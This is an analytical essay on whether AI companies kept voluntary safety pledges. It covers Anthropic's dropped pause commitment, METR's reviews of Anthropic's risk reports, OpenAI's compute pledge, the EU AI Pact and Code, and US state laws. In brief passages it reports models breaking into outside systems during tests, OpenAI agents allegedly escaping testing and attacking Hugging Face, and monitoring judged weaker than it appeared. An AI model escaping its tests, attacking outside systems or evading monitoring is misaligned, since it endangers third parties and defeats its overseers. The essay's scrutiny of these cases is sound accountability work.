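In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned promise to pause in a list of Anthropic's retreats. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed things that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real, but thinks that in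 several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. If Amodei is right, the company makes sacrifices it never promised while withdrawing some that it did promise, so its promises are a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Whether Anthropic kept the substitute promises

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of the reports in some circumstances. It also promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do.

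Anthropic has kept to its reporting schedule, publishing the first report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. By April, it had met two of its roadmap goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. The goals are not binding, and a firm that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet.

Anthropic was fairly candid in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. These are part of the ASL-3 protections it promised to maintain, so the gap was a lapse in one of the few promises that didn't depend on anyone else. Outsiders learned of the lapse because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *Risk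 Report* (2026) also lists limitations, including the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

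Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't use the veto and redacted nothing. Anthropic had written in its policy that outside reviewers would be free to publish anything except confidential information. The veto right didn't break that rule, which covers only the formal reviews Anthropic must commission when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request a review since April, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't requested one for the August report.

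In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would go further and give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, without waiting for other firms. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun doing this for six METR staff, who received company hardware and desks (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, though it can still redact confidential information.

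METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It had no veto over this review, unlike an earlier METR review, from which it removed nothing. The simplest explanation for the heavier redaction is that METR saw far more secrets the second time, but readers still have to take its judgement largely on trust.

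The same access also led to a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had clarified its main threshold for automated research in April, in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold counts as crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A company that both writes the threshold and judges whether it has been reached can make honest mistakes, and an outsider with access is the best check on them.

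In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that it is, arguing that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and has staff with close social ties to the labs, which METR acknowledges. An accountant with similar ties couldn't legally audit a company. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But its reviewers did strongly criticise Anthropic's report and publish the criticism, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

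### The other firms that loosened their pauses

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, barred the release of any model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and further development of any whose risk was still "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match its competitors, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

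Google DeepMind promised less to begin with. Under its May 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either put it on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. In February 2025, days before the Paris summit, it reframed its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless other firms did too. A year later, Anthropic made much the same distinction between its recommendations for the industry and its own commitments.

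Meta published its first framework that same month. It promised to stop developing a model with critical risks that it couldn't reduce, but it counted a risk only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. So from the start, the framework might have let Meta keep developing a model that could help someone make a weapon if a competitor's model could already do the same.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that all four firms had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and the firms' own documents support this. Its reviewers thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute also found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that it isn't clear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. These arrangements weaken a pledge to pause because they may let the people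 who would lose most from a pause overrule it.

Some of these firms have since backed the idea of a joint pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each proposal depended on several well-resourced companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping together on verifiable terms. None of the three firms offered to pause first or defined what would start or end the pause. These positions are equally consistent with a sincere belief that pausing alone doesn't work and with wanting credit for a pause that will probably never happen.

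### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, the month of the White House commitments, OpenAI launched a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Computing power is AI firms' scarcest resource, so this was as close to a cash pledge as anything they had offered.

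OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%.

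Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, after American senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company said the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole firm rather than a single team. Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety.

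The new pledge could amount to more computing power than the original. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 1,000 a few years later, the original pledge would total 20 units, while a fifth of everything would be 200. But the original was for one research problem and had a time limit. The new one has no time limit and covers whatever OpenAI counts as safety, which might include filtering harmful requests in its products. OpenAI has given outsiders no way to check either figure.

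Among the more demanding promises, OpenAI's pledge of computing power is the clearest example of an empty one. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI might have spent more later in the four years. But if it had been keeping its pledge, it could have answered the senators by publishing how much computing power the team had received.

### Letting governments test models first

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading AI firms had agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that of the biggest developers, only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything like that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

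Outside testing before release turned out to be practicable. Anthropic let Britain's AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American AI Safety Institute, and by December the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. The firms were late, but they did more or less what they had said they would.

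Google's record got worse while the other firms' records improved. Time reported in August 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it. Google said in its defence that other outside testers had taken part.

A company can also weaken this promise by giving testers less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, whereas one tester had had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could well explain some of the difference, but testers need time to explore to find unexpected dangers.

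Early in 2026, four firms that had signed the White House commitments in July 2023 went further than they had promised. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so that it could assess the risk of AI agents acting against the company from inside. Access to unreleased models is more than most firms gave the government institutes, though METR isn't a government body.

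Firms may have kept this promise better than the others because they give up less by keeping it. Government testers offer free expertise, including on weapons that private companies aren't allowed to know much about, and under these voluntary arrangements they couldn't block a release whatever they found. A firm loses some time and takes a small risk of leaks. Firms kept the promise less well when it threatened a launch date, as it may have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

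### What the order of the retreats suggests

Anthropic, which gets the best grades for safety, was the first of the four firms to add a broad competitor exit to its pause commitment, in October 2024, although the signalling view predicts that the most careful firms would keep their commitments longest. Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April, and Anthropic dropped its commitment altogether in February 2026. Within seventeen months, firms with quite different reputations had reached nearly the same position, which is consistent with pooling. Anthropic differs from the others in how much it did under its policy before changing it and how fully it explained the change, so an observer could have learned something from its conduct but not from the promise alone.

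Cheap talk explains the computing pledge well and the pauses moderately well, since firms tended to rewrite a threshold as their models approached it. It explains the ASL-3 safeguards and the decision to let METR's staff into the building less well, because a firm wouldn't bother with either if its promises were only cheap talk. Firms that keep a promise while it is moderately burdensome but rewrite it when it becomes very burdensome fit the signalling example in which detection is unlikely.

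If firms made pledges to forestall regulation, we would expect them to relax those pledges when the threat of regulation recedes. Most of the loosening did come after January 2025, when the Trump administration removed its predecessor's safety requirements, and Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for version 3.0. But Anthropic meant that it could no longer count on governments to make everyone stop, and a firm that wanted regulation would have made the same complaint. Anthropic's first broad exit also came before the election that changed the political climate.

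A better test came in September 2026, when political pressure had returned and competition was still fierce. Cotra (2026), a researcher on AI risk, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after their models broke into outside systems during tests. Neither company was carrying out a pause clause from 2023. The timing is consistent with an attempt to forestall regulation, since a law had become more likely, but the break-ins gave both companies good reason to slow down even without political pressure. Cotra doubts that outsiders can yet verify such slowdowns properly, because there is no settled way to measure the danger and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check.

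## What EU AI Pact signatories did before the law applied

Firms that signed the EU AI Pact gave up much less than firms that promised to pause. From September 2024 they pledged to start preparing for the AI Act, which the EU had already passed and which would bind them whether or not they signed. Their record can show whether signatories prepare early for a law, but it can't show much about whether they would sacrifice revenue for safety voluntarily.

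### The Commission's account of the first year

The main evidence is the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (December 2025). The Commission reported that all of the more than 230 companies that had signed by then had "initiated internal processes" to carry out the Pact's three core actions, and that more than half had gone further.

Initiating a process is a low bar. A company that had asked someone to draft an AI governance strategy could truthfully say it had started, even if the draft was never written.

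The Commission had received 105 progress reports, from fewer than half of the pledgers. The others weren't necessarily late, because each firm's report was due 12 months after it joined. According to Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact*, 116 firms were on the list at launch. If only those firms were due to report, 105 reports would be a response rate of about 90%. But the Commission doesn't explain how it knew what the firms that hadn't reported were doing.

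The claim that more than half went further is also hard to interpret, because it may partly count promises again. More than half of the first signatories had made extra pledges at the launch, and fifteen months later the European Commission supported its claim with almost the same examples, such as human oversight. A separate Commission summary, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, gives examples that sound more like things firms had done, such as providing free training, helping start-ups and adapting their existing processes for complying with EU data protection law. The Commission doesn't give the number of firms that did each.

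All of this comes from what firms told the Commission. Nobody appears to have independently audited the reports, and individual firms don't seem to have publicized their own much. The Commission offers only a short overview and a video of testimonials, so outsiders can't compare what Google and Porsche, for example, did in the first year.

Even completely honest reports could not isolate the Pact's effect, because they lack a comparison group and similar companies outside the Pact had the same law to prepare for. The Commission said that exchanges with other members often inspired firms to do more or to move faster. That would be a real effect of the Pact, and the reports might contain evidence for it, but firms may also have said this to be polite to the Commission, which organised the Pact.

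The summary includes some complaints, so at least some of the reports were not purely promotional. Pledgers said they needed standards and guidance sooner and had trouble working out how the Act fits with other laws.

### A pledge that became law within months

The Commission reported strong progress on AI literacy, which means making sure that staff understand the AI systems they work with. By then, the law had required this for ten months. The AI Act's general provisions, which include a literacy duty, applied from 2 February 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service. That was just over four months after the Pact's launch.

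Authorities did not start enforcing the rules already in force until August 2026, so a company could have spent a year and a half ignoring the duty to train its staff at fairly low risk. Signatories that trained their staff anyway deserve some credit, but so do non-signatories that did the same, and nobody has counted them.

Identifying high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, is a better test of early preparation because the rules for those systems were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. But a company must know which of its systems the rules cover before it can comply, so a firm that expected the deadline to hold would have done this work at some point even without a pledge.

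### Who went on to accept the Code of Practice

Another test of the Pact is whether its signatories accepted the European Commission's next, more demanding request. That request was a voluntary code for firms that build general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025 and described in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts wrote its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few firms with the most advanced models.

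Signing the Code brings more concrete benefits than signing the Pact. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, whether or not a firm signed the Code. A firm that signs can show that it complies by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty, while a firm that refuses has to show it some other way. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies had signed by the day before the duties applied. The Commission now lists 21 firms that accepted the whole Code, plus xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter.

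Comparing the Commission's two lists gives this picture for the better-known firms:

| | Accepted the whole Code | Accepted only the safety chapter | Did not sign the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Pact | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Samsung |
| Did not sign the Pact | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Mistral | xAI | Apple, Meta, Nvidia |

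Firms that signed the Pact were more likely to accept the whole Code. Twenty-six firms signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments or both. Six of the ten that also signed the Pact accepted the whole Code, compared with two of the other sixteen, Anthropic and Mistral. If signing the Pact and accepting the whole Code were unrelated, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur less than one time in fifty.

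Much of the gap probably reflects the kind of business each firm does. Several of the sixteen, such as Magic and 01.ai, probably sell little in Europe and had no reason to sign anything there. It is fairer to compare eight leading Western model developers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Pact and accepted the Code. Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not sign the Pact, and two of them accepted the Code in full.

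Signing the Pact was a good sign that a firm would accept the Code, but not signing didn't indicate much. Twelve of the Code's 21 full signatories never signed the Pact, and several of them are small model developers that may not have bothered with a pledge about staff training and governance strategies.

### Why some firms refused

Meta told a reporter in September 2024 that it hadn't ruled out joining the Pact later, but it never joined. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it wouldn't sign the Code either, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. That month, xAI said it supported the Code's safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach.

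xAI's choice is odd if a signature shows how careful a firm is, since it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks but failed the Future of Life Institute's index a year later. Mistral accepted all three chapters and failed too, while Meta refused the whole Code and did better than either. The Code's list therefore didn't separate careful firms from careless ones, at least by that measure, though a firm may show regulators more than it shows the public.

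Mistral also shows that a signature can reveal little about a firm's attitude to the law. ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact* repeats a description of Mistral as one of the AI Act's fiercest critics. On 3 July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter asking the EU to postpone the Act's main obligations for two years, including those on general-purpose models. The EU didn't postpone the rules on models, and Mistral signed the Code within a month of the letter. The simplest explanation is that the duties were coming anyway and the Code was the easiest way to meet them.

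The developers may also have made the Code easier to sign. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large technology firms had structural advantages early in the drafting and lobbied to weaken the text. That could explain why so many signed it, but not why Meta refused.

It is too early to judge how well firms have kept to the Code. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the firms had changed their safety practices in response. In an open letter that month, campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations,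 and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Pact's progress reports had the same weakness, but the Commission can now order evaluations, remove a model from the market or impose fines.

### How the law changed while firms were preparing

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The next month it said that feedback from the Pact's members on compliance and its financial burden had contributed to the amendments. This raises the suspicion that firms use pledges to forestall regulation, in this case by joining a friendly programme and then using it to get the law weakened.

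The changes that matter most here are these:

| Rule | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Applies August 2026 | Applies 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Applies August 2027 | Applies 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Firms ensure that staff are competent enough | Firms support literacy but needn't guarantee a level |
| Tools that make fake nude images, and AI-made child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

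The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, approved them later that month. They took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

The literacy change makes it harder to credit the Pact. Signatories had promised to promote literacy and the Commission had praised them for it, but the Commission had also just proposed softening the legal duty. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the final text keeps a duty on firms but no longer expects them to guarantee that every employee reaches a certain level.

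### Which pledgers asked for a delay

Few Pact signatories publicly called for the law to be delayed. The EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group, lists 58 names on its website under the letter that Mistral signed in July 2025. Only four of those people lead companies on the Pact list: Airbus, Dassault Systèmes, Mirakl and Parloa. They make up 7% of the letter's signatories, and their companies make up under 2% of the Pact's.

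Heise's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that, before the final negotiations in 2026, the heads of seven large technology companies demanded a radical simplification of Europe's digital rules. Three of the companies, Airbus, Nokia and SAP, were Pact signatories. In all, six of the more than 230 signatories signed one of the two letters.

Counting the firms that signed letters misses some of the lobbying, because firms can also lobby through trade associations. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in January 2026, compares clauses of the Omnibus with industry position papers. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include all the big technology firms, had asked the EU to delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after the relevant standards appeared. Google, which signed both the Pact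 and the Code, wanted firms to be able to process sensitive personal data to correct bias in any AI system, and the Commission proposed to widen that permission. Meta, which signed neither, made the bluntest request, a pause in implementing and enforcing the Act. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited replies for its *EU* page on the dispute.

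The resemblance between the papers and the bill is good evidence that the industry got much of what it wanted. It is weaker evidence that the papers influenced the Commission, which could have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. Lawmakers also rejected some of what the industry wanted. Much as industry groups had asked, the Commission proposed that firms no longer have to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council both restored the requirement in their versions of the bill, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*.

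### The case that the feedback was useful

The delay responded to a real practical problem, which was that the technical standards were late. Companies can most easily show that a high-risk system complies by following harmonised standards, which set out the law's requirements in technical detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026. Without the Omnibus, companies would have had to comply two months before that.

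People outside the Pact reported the same difficulties. Respondents to a public consultation raised problems with the literacy duty and with setting up national authorities, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland and the Czech Republic had also sought delays. An association of small firms asked for one because the standards were late. The postponement would probably have happened without the Pact.

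Critics accept that the standards were late but dispute whose fault it was. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil society groups called it especially regrettable that companies were citing the missing standards, since industry had played a large part in the work on them. If firms can slow the standards and then use their absence to postpone the law, they can forestall regulation long after a law has passed. But the firms that write standards aren't necessarily the ones that wanted more time, and writing standards for a new technology takes a long time even when everyone is trying.

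Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that they only give Brussels more time. This counts somewhat against the idea that lawmakers used the Pact as a trial run, because a trial run should have led them to rewrite the rules that didn't work, and they mostly moved the dates.

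On balance, a desire to forestall regulation does not explain the Pact's signatures well. The law had already passed when firms signed, hardly any signatories joined the public campaign for delay, and the most vocal advocates of delay, including Mistral and Meta, had not signed. That desire better explains how some signatories behaved afterwards, since telling the Commission what compliance costs is an easy way to ask for lighter requirements. The reports could help settle this, because the feedback would look like lobbying if the companies that complained most about the burden had prepared least, and like experience if they had prepared most.

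The delay has made the second core action, listing high-risk systems, a fairer test than it was. Companies that made their lists in 2025 expected to need them by August 2026, but most now won't need them until December 2027 or later. A signatory that keeps its list up to date and acts on it in the meantime will be doing more than the law yet requires. The Pact also stays open to new signatories until the Act applies in full, which is now August 2028, a year later than the EU first planned.

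## How signatories treated binding rules in the United States

Firms that joined the EU AI Pact knew that the AI Act would bind them anyway. The United States had no such law in 2023, so the firms that made promises at the White House could influence whether it passed one. A firm that intends to keep a promise loses fairly little when the promise becomes a legal duty, and it may even gain because its competitors then have to keep it too. Support for such a law is therefore a decent test of whether a firm intended to keep its promises.

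### What the bills would require

| Measure | What it would require | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train write and follow a safety plan, can shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year | The state can sue, mainly over serious harm or an imminent threat | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
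| SB 53, California | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, report publicly on new models, and tell the state about serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025; it applies from 2027 |
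| Federal override | States stop enforcing their own AI laws, for ten years in the 2025 version | None for AI firms | The Senate rejected the ten-year ban 99–1 |

SB 53 is the fairest test of the Seoul signatories because it mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, which is close to what the signatories had promised. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. SB 1047 went further by requiring yearly audits, which nobody had promised in 2023 or 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, still argued that it mostly required large AI firms to do the safety testing they had already committed to.

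After the Senate vote, supporters of a federal override tried again in November 2025 by seeking to add one to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to object, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the override out, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

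### Where six firms stood

| Firm | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it before it passed | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse | Asked for one |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| Microsoft | Its trade association TechNet opposed | Did not endorse | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
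| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance | Asked for relief from state laws |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | Did not endorse | No clear position |

Five of the six firms signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and of those five only Anthropic came close to supporting SB 1047. The sixth, xAI, hadn't signed, but its founder, Musk, wrote that California should probably pass the bill. This counts somewhat against the view that firms that signed early are more careful. However, Musk was speaking for himself, and he had been calling for AI regulation for years before he had an AI company.

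Even Anthropic's support was qualified. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a provision that would have let the state sue over poor safety practices before a catastrophe happened, and the legislators largely did. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company wasn't certain. Some of the firms' staff disagreed with their employers, and that September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Newsom in a letter to sign the bill.

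OpenAI's position on California's SB 53 is the most revealing, because it wanted voluntary agreements to count as compliance with the law. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed both, so its proposal would have made it compliant from the day the law took effect.

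There is a reasonable case for the first half of the request, because the EU can fine firms that break the AI Act, and making a firm prove the same thing twice doesn't make anyone safer. But federal testing agreements were voluntary and firms could leave them without penalty, so accepting one as compliance would have turned an enforceable duty back into a pledge. California's legislators gave OpenAI a much narrower concession, letting the state accept equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents.

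The firms were more supportive of the laws once they had passed. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, though by then she had negotiated amendments that made it much closer to SB 53. By November 2026, both also supported a comprehensive AI regulation bill that had not passed Congress (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI's earlier opposition to state laws therefore looks less like opposition to all binding rules than it did in 2024.

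xAI moved the other way. In December 2025 it sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to reveal what data they train on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Training data has only a loose connection to catastrophic risk, so a firm could consistently support SB 1047 and oppose this law. But Musk's support for safety legislation clearly didn't extend to every duty that would inconvenience xAI.

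Some of these firms showed their priorities through campaign spending. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was spending $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that started with over $100 million and wants one light national standard in place of state laws. Brockman's donation was personal, and OpenAI said it wasn't funding such groups. Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

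Meta's case is the clearest of these. It signed pledges at the White House and in Seoul, opposed SB 1047, and then spent heavily to influence state lawmakers, which fits forestalling well. Anthropic's spending fits signalling better, because the money supported rules that would bind it. Its support for SB 53 is hard to call capture, even if its existing framework made the law easy to follow. Capture would require the law to be bad for the public, and SB 53 asks firms to publish their safety policies and follow them.

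### Reasons for keeping a pledge and opposing a law

The most common reason firms give for opposing state laws is that the rules could differ from state to state. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the country needed federal AI policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Kwon also warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that leaving California wouldn't help them, since the bill covered any developer doing business there, and that Kwon hadn't criticised any of its provisions in his letter.

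The argument that state laws form a patchwork is strongest when those laws conflict, and the two that regulate frontier developers hardly conflict. California gives a firm 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, so a firm that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The patchwork is greater in other areas. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes state legislatures concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions, where a company serving the whole country could well face incompatible rules.

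The argument also implies that the firm should want a federal law of similar strength. The ten-year ban would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which is the main reason Amodei opposed it. A firm that lobbied for the ban was asking for no rules on the most dangerous models, at least until Congress passed some. A firm that wants a federal law to replace the state ones can much more credibly claim to be keeping its pledge.

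Meta had a more specific objection to SB 1047. It releases the weights of many of its models, and it argued that developers shouldn't be held responsible for what others do with a model after downloading it. This is a difficulty with applying the bill to open models, and the White House commitments had not included responsibility for other people's misuse. The objection is weaker against SB 53, which mainly requires a firm to follow its own framework.

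When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous. A careful firm could agree with all of this, so opposition to SB 1047 is only moderate evidence against a firm. Silence about SB 53 is harder to explain, because that bill was much milder and legislators had removed a provision for outside audits before passing it.

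### How a voluntary promise acquires a penalty

Under SB 53, a firm writes and publishes its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the firm fails to follow it. The firm can still weaken its promises, but it must publish any significantly changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the firm is following its framework, unless the firm made them reasonably and in good faith.

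In the signalling example, a $1 million fine adds little to what a firm loses when it is caught. SB 53's framework duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine matters more if violations add up, or if customers and investors react to an official finding that the firm broke its word.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have been the first alleged breach of the law (Nolan 2026). OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, its framework seemed to require safeguards against a model deceiving the company, sabotaging its work or otherwise acting against its wishes. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also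 work independently for long periods. It told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" with the law.

Much in this dispute depends on who interprets the framework. OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous sentence and interpreted it. A court might be less generous, since judges often read unclear contract wording against the party that drafted it. But a framework isn't a contract, and no judge has ruled on this law.

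General consumer law can also penalize a firm for breaking a promise, even if the firm has no framework. A company that tells customers it tests its products carefully, when it doesn't, may be making a deceptive claim. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI on this sort of theory. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT.

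### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the agents that escaped from its tests in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit relies on OpenAI's public statements about safety, but its opening allegations don't mention the pledges the company signed with governments.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before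 the attack and learned of it only from Hugging Face.

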